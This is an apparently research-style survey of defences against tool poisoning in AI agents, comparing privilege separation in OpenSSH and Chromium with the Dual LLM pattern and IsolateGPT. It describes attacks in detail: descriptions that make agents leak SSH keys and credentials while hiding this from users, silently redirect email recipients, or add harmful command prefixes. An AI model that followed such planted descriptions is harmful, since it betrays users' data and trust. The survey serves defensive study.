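# Process separation as a defence against poisoned tool descriptions in AI agents

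## AI agents, tool descriptions and privilege separation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A chatbot only produces text, but an agent can also look up a calendar, move money between accounts or send an email. It does this through tools, which are functions in other programs that the model can request by name once developers have connected them. The model gets its information about each tool from the tool description, a short text written by the tool's provider. The provider may be the agent's own developer, a large company, or a stranger who recently published a package.

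A dishonest provider can hide instructions in a tool's description, an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. One proposed defence is to split the program so that the part exposed to attackers runs as a separate process without the powers an attacker wants. The idea comes from operating-system security and is more than twenty years old. It worked well for OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, and later for web browsers. Whether it works for agents depends on who wrote the text the model reads and on what the model can then cause to happen.

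### How an agent works

The software around the model is the harness. It assembles the model's input, receives the model's requests and runs the tools. The planner is the model call that chooses the next tool and its arguments, meaning the particular values the tool needs, such as an amount and an account number. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, write the cycle down formally, and in plain notation it comes to this:

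```
action = planner(memory, descriptions of all tools)
result = run(tool, arguments)      [if the action is a tool call]
memory = update(memory, action, result)
```

Memory consists of the conversation, earlier actions and the tools' results. The cycle repeats until the planner produces an ordinary reply instead of a tool call.

The planner receives every tool description on every pass, whether or not the agent ever uses the tool. A malicious description can therefore influence the agent from the first pass onward, whereas a malicious web page can do so only if the agent opens it. Because the planner receives all the descriptions together, a sentence about one tool can also change how the model uses another, which is called cross-tool poisoning.

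Shi and colleagues define an attacker who only replaces some of the tool descriptions and leaves every tool's code unchanged. The attack succeeds if, at some step, the planner picks the attacker's action when it would have picked a different one given honest descriptions.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Most recent work on tool poisoning concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to connect to tools and receive their descriptions. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. Before that, developers wrote a custom connector for each combination of model provider and data source, or relied on plugin systems that tied them to one vendor (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, *Systematization of Knowledge*, 2025).

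The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application, for example Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. The host creates one client for each server, and that client maintains a connection to that server only.

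A local server already runs as its own process. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specification, the client launches the server as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages over the server's standard input and output, one message per line. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) document specifies that the host keeps the full conversation, that each server receives only the information it needs, and that servers should not be able to "see into" other servers.

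The separation built into MCP mostly doesn't protect against poisoned tool descriptions, because it limits what servers can read. The host still fetches the tool lists of every connected server and combines them into a single registry that the model can access. A weather server cannot read the messages of a bank's server, but their tool descriptions can sit a few lines apart in the planner's input.

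### From description to effect in five steps

A tool description passes through these steps on its way to doing anything, good or bad:

1. The server sends it. A client requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, its description and a schema of the arguments it accepts.
2. The harness puts the description in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds.
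3. The planner proposes a call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. Outside the model, nothing has happened yet.
4. The harness runs the call. It intercepts the planner's request, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model.
5. Data or effects leave the machine. An email reaches its recipient, or a bank moves the money.

With a remote server the last two steps partly coincide, since the arguments leave the machine as soon as the harness sends the call.

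The protocol leaves the second step almost entirely to the host. MCP standardises how context is exchanged but does not dictate how an application manages it. Some hosts load every description at the outset, while others can use what the overview calls progressive tool discovery and load descriptions as they become relevant, which at least reduces the number in context at once. A description can also change during use. A server may notify the client that its tools have changed, and the client then typically requests the new list, so a user who read a description carefully on installation may not have read the one the model now receives.

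The Model Context Protocol specification for tools requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional properties describing its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule does not cover the tool's description, a separate field meant to inform the model. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the user the call's arguments before sending it. Both recommendations apply between the third and fourth steps. Gaire and colleagues identify the host as the point that enforces policy, and report that human approval is the primary defence against harmful agent actions and often the only one.

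### The account-backup example

Shi and colleagues illustrate cross-tool poisoning with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to move $5,000 from account A to account B. The agent has separate tools for verifying the user's identity, making transfers, sending email and backing up account information. If the tool descriptions were honest, the planner would verify the user and then make the transfer.

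However, an attacker controls the description of the account-backup tool. After the normal explanation of what the tool does, the attacker has added a notice, worded like a security procedure, that account information must be sent to an outside address for verification before any transfer. The planner reads this along with everything else and adds an email to its plan, which sends the account details to the attacker. The transfer can still go through, giving the user what they asked for.

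The backup tool never runs in this example, and its code could be flawless. The legitimate email tool does exactly what the planner requests, using the user's own email account. The attacker needed to compromise only a minor tool that nobody watches closely, such as the backup tool or a weather lookup, rather than the bank's server or the email server.

The obvious responses therefore look poor. Removing the email tool because it was used in the theft would disable a legitimate tool, and the user would be without it the next time a task required an email. Shi and colleagues make this objection to defences that detect an injected action and then hide the corresponding tool. Scanning descriptions for mentions of other tools would also flag legitimate descriptions, such as that of the transfer tool in the example, which properly requires verification first.

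### Processes, and three things called isolation

An operating-system process is a running program together with what the system keeps for it. It has its own memory, which unrelated processes cannot alter. It also has a set of open files and connections. On Unix systems, the process refers to each of these by a number called a file descriptor, which works as a permission to use that file or connection. The process runs under a user identity, which determines which other files it may open and which operations the system will perform for it. The most powerful identity, the superuser, can do nearly everything.

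Processes with separate memory have to communicate by sending messages, for instance through a socket, a two-way channel that the operating system provides. A process can also send an open file descriptor through a socket, which gives the receiver access to one file that it could not have opened itself.

Two programs that run under the same user identity can generally open the same files, even if they run in separate processes with separate memory. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a local server and the client that launched it may have equivalent privileges, that a malicious server can already execute any code it likes because it is running, and that the standard-stream connection "is not a sandbox". Giving a local server fewer rights than the host therefore requires separate restrictions.

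Writers on agent security use "isolation" for at least three arrangements, and it is easy to credit one with the benefits of another.

A sandbox around a tool limits the files, network and commands that the tool's program can reach, and enforces those limits from outside the program. The Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that if an attacker runs code inside the program, the restricted environment helps to keep that code from damaging the system or reading the user's files. If the account-backup tool had included malicious code, a sandbox could have contained it. But in the example the tool's code never runs, so sandboxing it has no effect. A sandbox around the email tool would still have to let emails out for the tool to work.

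Process separation of the model-facing component splits the harness itself into two processes. One handles the model's input and output but cannot execute tools and does not hold the user's credentials. The other receives requests from the first and carries out the ones it accepts. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies the OpenSSH model to agents in this way. In the running example, the planner would still read the poisoned description and propose the email, but the proposal would have to cross an interface where a validator, a component that accepts or rejects a proposed action before it runs, can examine it. A planner under an attacker's influence cannot bypass the validator or open the credentials file. If the validator approves the email, the email still goes out.

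Context separation gives different model calls different text. If the call that decides whether to send an email never receives the account-backup description, that description cannot influence the decision directly. Shi and colleagues propose a defence of this kind. Context separation neither requires a process boundary nor follows from one. A single process can make two model calls with different inputs, and a harness split across ten processes could still send the model every description in one text.

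### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Privilege separation means dividing a program so that the part exposed to attack lacks the powers an attacker wants. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) is the standard account and applies the technique to OpenSSH.

The OpenSSH server accepts connections from anyone on the internet. It needs superuser rights for certain jobs, such as checking passwords, proving the machine's identity with a private key and creating terminals for users who log in. In the older design, the process that handled a connection kept those rights until the connection closed. Most of its work, such as decoding packets and decompressing data, did not need them, but a programming error in any of that code could give a remote attacker control of the whole machine.

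Provos and colleagues divided the work between two processes. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child. The child makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so that it cannot access any files, and switches to a user identity that nothing else uses. It accepts data from the network only after these two steps, and it receives everything the connecting party sends.

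When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request through a socket to the monitor, which checks the request, performs the operation and returns the result. The requests are deliberately narrow, so the child never sees the machine's private key or the password database. It can submit a hash (a short digest of the data exchanged) and get back a signature, or submit a password and learn whether the login succeeded.

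The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. A fixed table lists the permitted request types, and at the start only two are valid, one for the key exchange parameters and one for the signature. After the key exchange, the child can only request to look up a user name, and after that, requests to authenticate become valid. If the child sends a request that is not valid at that stage, the monitor terminates. Once the user has logged in, the monitor replaces the child with a new process that has that user's ordinary rights. The monitor still handles a few operations that need more rights, such as opening a terminal and passing its file descriptor to the new process.

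About 75 per cent of OpenSSH's own code runs in the unprivileged part. Including outside libraries, the share is 67.7 per cent, or 17,589 lines. The change was modest, altering about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones. Logging in took 0.777 seconds, compared with 0.775 before.

From these shares, Provos and colleagues roughly estimate that two thirds of newly found errors will no longer lead to extra privileges, assuming that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. Their review of five actual flaws is more persuasive. In each case, privilege separation would have kept the attacker from gaining superuser rights. One flaw was in an outside compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own source could not have found it. Some of the flaws were still unknown when they built the separation, so the design protected against errors they had not known about. OpenSSH's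 documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

Google's Chrome browser applied the same principle on a larger scale. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis compare its design to that of OpenSSH's server. A rendering engine parses web pages and runs their scripts inside a sandbox, while a separate browser kernel stores the passwords and cookies and handles the file system and the network. To test the division, they took the flaws disclosed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the preceding year and worked out which part of Chrome each would have affected. The architecture would have mitigated 38 of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code. They note that an attacker who takes over the rendering engine cannot read the user's files, but can act as any web site and obtain every site's cookies, because the engine acts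 for all sites and the kernel does not distinguish one site's requests from another's.

### Where the comparison with OpenSSH weakens

OpenSSH's monitor makes checks that have exact answers, such as whether the table permits a request at this stage and whether a password matches. In the running example, however, a validator receives a well-formed request to send account details to an email address. The user installed the email tool and presumably wants it to work. People sometimes email account details to an accountant or a spouse, and such an email can look just like the attacker's. The difference is whether the user wanted the email sent, and a one-line request about a transfer doesn't list every step the user would accept. Fokou notes the same problem with deleting files, where the harm depends on whether the file was temporary or held a configuration.

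Exact rules can still stop some attacks. A rule that emails may go only to people in the user's address book would stop the theft in the example, and a monitor could enforce it as strictly as OpenSSH enforces its table. But the rule would also block the user's first email to a new landlord, and it would not stop a harmful message to someone already in the address book.

OpenSSH could also respond to a forbidden request by terminating the connection. Provos and colleagues wanted the worst consequence of an error to be denial of service to the attacker alone. Termination comes close to that, because a child process that sends forbidden requests is presumably controlled by whoever is at the other end. An agent's planner, however, is working on the user's task even while it follows someone else's text, so if the validator stops the run, the user loses the transfer.

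A privilege-separated design must also define what the separated component may legitimately request. Before login, the OpenSSH child can request almost nothing from the monitor. After login, it holds all the user's rights, which adds little risk because the person controlling it can run commands as that user anyway. The planner resembles the child after login, because an agent that could never get an email sent or a payment made would be of little use. But someone who has never logged in may influence the planner by writing a tool description. The closer precedent is therefore probably a compromised rendering engine in Chrome, which cannot access the file system but can still misuse everything it is normally allowed to request.

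An attacker targeting OpenSSH needs a programming error, which programmers can fix once they know of it. An AI agent may have no comparable error to fix, because a planner that acts on a tool description is doing what its developers built it to do.

### Attack success rate, utility and AgentDojo

Researchers measure both attack success rate and utility, because a validator that rejected every tool call would stop every attack but make the agent useless. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's chosen action occurs. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly, and careful studies report it both with and without an attack.

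Attack success and task completion rates can both be high. If the agent emails the account details and then makes the $5,000 transfer, the run counts as both a successful attack and a completed task. Shi and colleagues found that cross-tool poisoning generally did little damage to utility, so a compromised agent can still appear to be working normally.

The step at which a study counts an attack as successful also matters. Under the formal definition in Shi and colleagues' paper, an attack succeeds as soon as the attacker's action appears in the planning, the third of the five steps. Another study might count a success only once the email has left the machine. A validator operates between those two points, so the same run could be a successful attack under one definition and a failed one under the other.

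Researchers have tested many of the designs of the past two years on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 for evaluating attacks on agents and defences against them. It contains 97 user tasks and 76 different tools in four simulated settings: banking, the workplace chat service Slack, travel booking and office work. Its original attacks place hostile text in the data that tools return. Researchers who study poisoned descriptions must add their own, choosing which tools to poison and how to word the text, so two attack success rates measured on AgentDojo may come from quite different attacks. The benchmark is also small, so with one run of each task, a single task changes a measured rate by about one percentage point.

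## 2023 and 2024: separating models and apps

Two designs older than both AgentDojo and the Model Context Protocol tried to limit what text from outsiders could make an agent do. In a 2023 blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison proposed giving the tools to one large language model (LLM) and that text to another. He presented this as an idea, with no measurements. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *ISOLATEGPT*, built a working system that runs each third-party app in its own process, with its own model. They first posted the paper in March 2024 and presented it at the network security conference NDSS in 2025.

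### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison wanted an assistant that could read his email and act on it. Such an assistant mixes the user's request and outsiders' text in one prompt, so it might follow an emailed instruction to delete all the user's messages. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights tricks it into misusing its own rights. The best defence available in 2023 was to have the user approve each action. Willison expected this to fail, because people who see many approval dialogs learn to click "OK" as fast as they can.

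His alternative has two models and a controller. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model handles any text an outsider could have written and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, calls the models and displays results. It stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variable names.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

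1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the latest email and names a variable, VAR1, to hold it.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text in VAR1.
4. The privileged model requests that the quarantined model summarise VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer in VAR2. It reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
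6. The privileged model requests that the controller display VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to delete everything, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can only produce text. That text is stored in VAR2 and shown to the user, and the privileged model never reads it. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

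The privileged model can also pass a variable to a tool as an argument, which weakens the protection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a quarantined model that finds an email address in an untrusted text and a privileged model that then sends a message to that address. A hostile text could presumably supply the attacker's address. They also point out that a reply drafted by the quarantined model may hide sensitive data or contain instructions aimed at the user's coworkers, even though the privileged model never reads it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, states formally that an injection in this pattern can only corrupt an answer, but that the attacker chooses how the answer depends on everything in the query, including any secrets.

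Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He worried most about its complexity, because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste all the work spent on keeping it out. The pattern also doesn't protect users if an attacker persuades them to copy text in or out by hand. In 2025 he added a note that CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, addresses a flaw in his proposal.

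### What the privileged model still reads

The Dual LLM pattern is context separation, so what matters is which text each model receives, and the privileged model receives the tool descriptions.

The privileged model can hardly work without tool descriptions because, as *TRUSTDESC* (2026) points out, a model cannot see how a tool works inside and has only the description to go by. Willison assumes that the privileged model's input comes from trusted sources, mainly the user. This is reasonable when the assistant's developer has written all the tool instructions, but not when strangers supply the tools.

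In the account-backup example, the privileged model would still read the false security notice. If it followed the notice, the controller would send the email, because the controller carries out the privileged model's requests. The quarantined model would never run. The variables wouldn't help either, since the privileged model could put the variable holding the account details into the email without seeing them.

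So the pattern guards against hostile text in tool outputs but not in tool descriptions. Dongol's proofs don't cover descriptions either, because Dongol excludes tool poisoning from the analysis.

### IsolateGPT's threat model

IsolateGPT considers the threat from people who write tools. It calls each third-party extension an app, which consists of a natural-language description for the model and, in most cases, addresses to which the system can send requests. In ChatGPT and similar systems of the time, one model read the conversation and the descriptions of all the apps in a shared context. Wu and colleagues compare this to early web browsers, which did too little to isolate sites from one another.

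Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who can publish a malicious app in the system's app store, trick the user into installing one from elsewhere, or send hostile content to a legitimate app, for instance by email. The attacker wants to control other apps or the model, or to steal data from another app or the system's memory. Wu and colleagues assume that the model and the machine it runs on are not malicious, though they accept that prompt injection can still mislead the model. They also include accidents, such as two legitimate apps whose instructions conflict.

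IsolateGPT excludes attacks that stay inside a single app. It does not try to prevent a malicious email from taking over the email app, but it does try to prevent the email app from then getting documents out of the user's cloud drive.

### The hub and the spokes

A central component, the hub, receives the user's requests. It contains a language model that chooses apps (the planner), a memory of the user's past interactions, and an operator. The operator is an ordinary program with a fixed flow of execution that handles all traffic between the hub's parts and the apps.

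Each app runs in its own spoke, which has a separate operator, memory and language model instance. The spoke's model reads the app's instructions and uses the app to carry out the user's request. During execution, an instruction in one app's description therefore reaches that app's model but not the models that run other apps. Some spokes, called vanilla spokes, contain no app. They answer ordinary questions or combine the results of several apps that don't need to exchange data.

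Only operators send messages between spokes and the hub. The language models never do so directly, and no spoke can contact another. This resembles the narrow interface around OpenSSH's monitor, and for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues wanted to prevent untrustworthy apps from using their messages to manipulate the component that carries them.

IsolateGPT runs the hub and the spokes as separate operating-system processes and restricts them with two Linux facilities. Seccomp limits the requests that a process can make to the operating system, and setrlimit caps its processor time, its memory and the size of the files it can create. An app can send network requests only to its own root domain, such as example.com. IsolateGPT thus combines process separation, sandboxing and, at least while apps run, context separation.

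Apps still have to work together sometimes. Each spoke receives a general list of functionalities, such as web browsing or meeting scheduling, but does not learn which apps the user has installed. When it needs help, the exchange takes this form:

```
spoke to hub:   (temporary ID, functionality needed)
hub to spoke:   (temporary ID, request format, response format)
spoke to hub:   (temporary ID, functionality, request)
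hub to spoke:   (temporary ID, response)
```

The temporary identifiers hide the name of the other app and make it harder for an app to invent a collaboration. Operators drop messages in the wrong format. Software may be able to fully check dates, whole numbers and web addresses, but not free text, because a hostile instruction is a valid string. The design therefore relies on the user to screen free-text messages.

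Users can give permission once, for a session or permanently, but they can't give permanent permission for irreversible actions such as purchases or sending email. Either the app's developer or the store's reviewers may label actions as irreversible, so a dishonest developer could omit the label from an app distributed outside the store.

### One request through two apps

Wu and colleagues use the example of a user who wants to email John Doe a file, annual_report.pdf, from a cloud drive. The request passes through IsolateGPT as follows:

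1. The hub operator receives the request and gives it to the planner, together with the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available and installed apps.
2. The planner chooses email as the primary app and the cloud drive as a secondary app that the email app will depend on.
3. The hub operator collects data the email app will need from the hub's memory, perhaps John Doe's address. It starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, passes on the request and the data.
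4. The email spoke's model makes its own plan and finds that it needs a file from somewhere else.
5. The email spoke's operator asks the hub operator for file retrieval. The hub compares this with the planner's earlier plan, which includes the cloud drive, so the request looks normal.
6. The hub operator returns a temporary identifier and the formats for the request and the response.
7. The email spoke's model helps to write the request for annual_report.pdf. Its operator sends this to the hub operator, which relays it to the cloud drive's spoke once the user agrees.
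8. The operator of the cloud drive's spoke checks the format, and the spoke's model uses the app to get the file. The operator checks the response and sends it to the hub operator.
9. The hub operator relays the response to the email spoke, again with the user's consent. The email spoke's operator checks the format before its model receives the file.
10. The user approves the email and the app sends it. The result travels back through the two operators to the user.

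The design calls for the user's consent to the request for a functionality, the message that follows and the response. The user must also permit data to be passed to the email app and approve the email itself, so a user who has granted nothing in advance could face five dialogs for one attachment. Session and permanent permissions exist largely to reduce that number.

A hostile email changes the sequence at the fifth step. Suppose the user only asked for a summary of the latest message, and the message tells the email app's model to fetch a sensitive document. The request for file retrieval does not appear in the hub's plan, so the permission dialog shows a warning.

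### Results against attacks

For comparison, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, which has the same features but runs all apps in one shared context. Both systems date from 2024 and used GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, so the rates could differ today. A newer model might resist more of the same attacks, and newer attacks might get past it.

The large test combined an existing benchmark, InjecAgent, with 544 additional attacks on data in the system's memory, for a total of 1,598 attacks. Of these, 20.2 per cent succeeded against VanillaGPT. Many of the others failed because GPT-4 itself recognised the injected instructions. Attacks that stole data from one app through another succeeded most often, about a third of the time.

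The paper uses a different measure for IsolateGPT, counting how often a permission dialog appeared, because an attack on another app or on the hub's memory can succeed only if the user permits the request. A dialog appeared for 7.6 per cent of the attacks, or about 120, and always carried a warning. Even a user who approved every request would therefore have let through at most 7.6 per cent, well below VanillaGPT's rate.

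Real users' behaviour is harder to predict, because the dialogs in this test all came from attacks. Someone using the system daily would also see them for legitimate requests, and Willison's worry about clicking "OK" applies to that situation. The warnings ought to help if they are rare in ordinary use.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes InjecAgent as a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in data that the agent processes. In tool poisoning, the hostile text is in the tool's description, so the 7.6 per cent figure is weak evidence of what happens when the hub's planner reads a description written by an attacker.

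In two of four smaller case studies, isolation works without any help from the user. In the first, a malicious ride-hailing app, Quick Ride, instructs the model to add $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail, and VanillaGPT's model does so. In IsolateGPT the instruction has no effect outside Quick Ride's own spoke, and a vanilla spoke compares the two fares. In the second, both apps are honest. Creative Muse's description requires the model to treat every query as a prompt for fiction, and Symptom Solver's requires it to diagnose patients factually. A user who reports fatigue and persistent pain gets a mixture of story and diagnosis from VanillaGPT, but only the diagnosis from IsolateGPT. This conflict does come from the tool descriptions, and separating the apps' contexts resolves it.

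In the remaining two case studies, the defence depends on the user refusing permission. In the first, an outsider's email instructs the model to steal a document from Google Drive by emailing it out, then delete both the email it received and the one it sent. VanillaGPT does all of this. IsolateGPT asks for permission to contact the drive, and the attack stops when the user refuses. In the second, a user has told a medical app about recent heart surgery and later asks a travel app to book a flight to Paris. VanillaGPT includes the surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT also tries to pass on the medical details, but asks first. When the user declines, the travel app receives too little information to make the booking, and the user has to type in what it needs. According to the instructions for repeating these experiments, the reviewer must deny the requests to get the published result.

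### Functionality, time and cost

IsolateGPT completed as many tasks as VanillaGPT. On benchmarks from LangChain, a framework for building agents, both systems correctly completed every task that needed one app or several apps working separately. When apps had to collaborate, both gave the correct final answer 95 per cent of the time and followed the expected steps 76 per cent of the time. On tasks that needed no apps, IsolateGPT's answers scored 0.70 for similarity to the expected text and VanillaGPT's scored 0.71.

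Some of these tasks are rather artificial. The benchmark for several separate apps has 26 typing apps, one for each letter of the alphabet, and tests whether the system can use them to spell out a string. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real use may be more complicated.

They report that the additional time was under 30 per cent for 75.73 per cent of queries, which comes to 78 of the 103 they tested. The average times show where the rest of the delay fell. The last column here follows from the averages:

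| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT, seconds | IsolateGPT, seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 22% |
| Several separate apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 | 116% |
| Several collaborating apps | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 | 99% |

Isolation between apps matters most when a request involves more than one app, and those requests took about twice as long. The headline figure looks better partly because 42 of the 103 queries used no apps. Almost all of the delay came from retrieving data from memory and from the language models, which had to plan in the hub and again in each spoke. The researchers started every spoke from scratch for each query, which a system in daily use would not need to do. But they also granted all permissions automatically, so the times exclude the seconds a person would spend reading permission dialogs.

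Wu and colleagues also compared costs on a tenth of the queries and found that IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. They expected this to matter less as models became cheaper and faster.

### Which component reads the descriptions

When IsolateGPT chooses an app, the hub's planner reads the apps' descriptions. Wu and colleagues list the planner's inputs as the user's query, the context of the conversation, and the available and installed apps "along with their functionality descriptions". LlamaIndex, another framework for building applications on language models, distributes the system under its earlier name as an add-on, *SecGPT Pack*. Developers can therefore try it, but the release doesn't show that any product uses it. In the source code reproduced in LlamaIndex's *Secgpt*, the hub likewise collects information about all the tools and passes it to the planner with the query and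 the stored conversation.

When the planner chooses an app, the apps' descriptions are therefore side by side in one model's context again. The spokes separate the apps only after that choice. The planner runs in a protected process, and no app can alter its memory or read its files, but a poisoned description doesn't need to do either because the hub passes it to the planner.

Wu and colleagues consider the hub's judgement reliable because it rests on a non-malicious query, vetted descriptions and vetted data. They assume that someone reviews an app's functionalities before it appears in the store, but the paper doesn't design this review process, even though the defence depends heavily on it. Their attacker can also trick the user into installing an app from outside the store, where the review would not have taken place. Even inside the store, a reviewer would have to notice every sentence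 that might sway a language model.

The warnings also depend on this assumption. The hub flags a request as unexpected if it doesn't match the planner's earlier plan. Suppose the account-backup app's description includes a claim that every transfer requires a confirmation email, and the planner therefore lists the email app as a secondary app. A spoke's later request to send an email would then match the plan. The user would still have to approve the collaboration and the email, but would not see the warning that appeared with every dialog in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues did not test this, though Li and colleagues later used a malicious description to make the planner leave out a competing app.

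### What an app can do with data it receives

An app can also still do whatever its ordinary job requires. In the two-app request, the email app legitimately receives annual_report.pdf. If its developer is dishonest, the app can copy the report to the developer's own server. The network restriction allows traffic to the app's root domain, so it offers little protection when the app needs to contact that server to do its work. Running the email app in a separate process keeps it from opening the rest of the cloud drive, but doesn't stop it from copying the report.

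A malicious app can also do harm within its own task. Quick Ride can't change Metro Hail's fare, but it can misstate its own. Wu and colleagues mention a flight-booking app that secretly buys the most expensive ticket. IsolateGPT's only protection here is that the user must approve the purchase and may notice the price. Once the user has supplied a passport number for the booking, nothing in the design controls what the airline app's developer does with it.

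## 2025: attacks carried by tool descriptions

IsolateGPT's designers assumed that someone had vetted each app's description before the hub's planner read it. The Model Context Protocol does not guarantee such vetting. Anyone can publish a server, and the specification does not require clients to validate the descriptions they receive (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*). In April 2025 two security companies showed what an attacker could do with an unchecked description, and academic researchers then measured how often such attacks worked.

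### Three variants from Invariant Labs

The term tool poisoning comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which the company published on 1 April. It describes three variants.

In the simplest of these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that the user intends to use. Invariant Labs built a tool that adds two numbers but also accepts a free-text note. Its description included instructions to read two files, copy their contents into the note, and hide this from the user by explaining the mathematics of addition. One file was a configuration file in which the code editor Cursor often keeps credentials for other MCP servers, and the other was the user's private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed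 little more than the tool's name, and even its extended view left out the private key.

In the second variant, a rug pull, the server offers an honest description and replaces it after the user approves the tool. Invariant Labs compares this to packages in the Python Package Index that turn malicious after people start relying on them.

The third variant, shadowing, is a case of cross-tool poisoning, which Shi and colleagues later tested with their own attacks. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false technical notice that all emails had to go to one particular address. Cursor's agent then sent every email there, even when the user had named someone else. The interaction log showed the change of recipient only in the arguments of the call. An attacker who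 combines shadowing with a rug pull may never appear in the log, because the agent uses only trusted tools.

Invariant Labs, which sells defences against such attacks, ran all the experiments in the notice on Cursor and gave no success rates. It also named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier as susceptible. Willison added that the weakness isn't specific to MCP, because it arises whenever a model has tools and reads text from people the user shouldn't trust.

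### Influence without a call

Three weeks later, *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that a server can influence the model even if the agent never calls one of its tools, because the client adds the tool descriptions to the model's context as soon as it connects to the server. Trail of Bits called this line jumping.

Its example was a tool that supposedly reported on the user's computer. The description falsely stated that the computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. A question about free disk space could trigger the command.

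User consent to run a tool doesn't prevent this, because the attack works without the tool running. MCP's separate connections don't prevent it either, because a malicious server doesn't need a connection to the other servers if it can get the model to pass on its requests.

### MCPTox

In August 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues published *MCPTox*, which gave the first large set of success rates. They collected 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers in eight application areas. Each test case pairs a harmless user request with one poisoned tool. They had a language model write the cases after showing it a server's legitimate tools and a few examples, and required that one of those legitimate tools be able to carry out the harmful action. They then checked by hand that the action was feasible and that the model had not invented any arguments.

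The cases follow three templates:

| What the poisoned description does | Cases | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a useful function; when the user asks for it, the model misuses a legitimate tool | 224 | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background check; during a related task, the model misuses a legitimate tool | 548 | 26.7% |
| Sets a rule that changes an argument of the legitimate tool the user needs | 725 | 46.7% |

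The case counts add up to 1,497, but the paper's text gives a total of 1,348 without explaining the difference. The most successful template is the one closest to Invariant Labs' email experiment. Wang and colleagues suspect it is harder to notice because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted and only one value is wrong.

For each test, they placed the poisoned tool among the server's legitimate tools in the system prompt, submitted the request and recorded which calls the model proposed. They did not run the calls, so a success means that the attack reached the third of the five steps from description to effect. They also counted a success only when the model proposed a legitimate tool for the harmful action. If it proposed the poisoned tool itself, they recorded a failure because they considered the attack no longer stealthy. These cases made up about 19 per cent of the failures,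 so the success rates understate how often a description swayed the model.

The 20 agents used 16 models, and Wang and colleagues tested four of these both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 per cent, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9 and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2. The average was 36.5 per cent. At the low end, one Qwen3 model with reasoning switched off followed the attacker in 5.1 per cent of cases.

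The models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues say this is because requests such as sending an email or reading a file contain nothing that a filter for harmful content would catch. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the instruction. Marking the instruction as important reduced the success rate of attacks that changed an argument from 47.7 to 6.4 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but across all models it raised success slightly.

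They also moved attack texts from InjecAgent, the benchmark behind most of IsolateGPT's test cases, into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. The model reads a tool's result immediately before its next decision, whereas a description is one of many and has to specify when its instruction applies. The InjecAgent texts contained only the harmful action, with no condition for when to take it.

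Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their evidence from the Qwen3 family is mixed. Switching on reasoning raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every size, but larger models weren't consistently more susceptible. With reasoning on, the success rate was 41.8 per cent for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1 per cent for 14 billion, 58.5 per cent for 32 billion and 50.6 per cent for 235 billion. Very weak models may also resist the attack simply because they can't carry out a two-part instruction.

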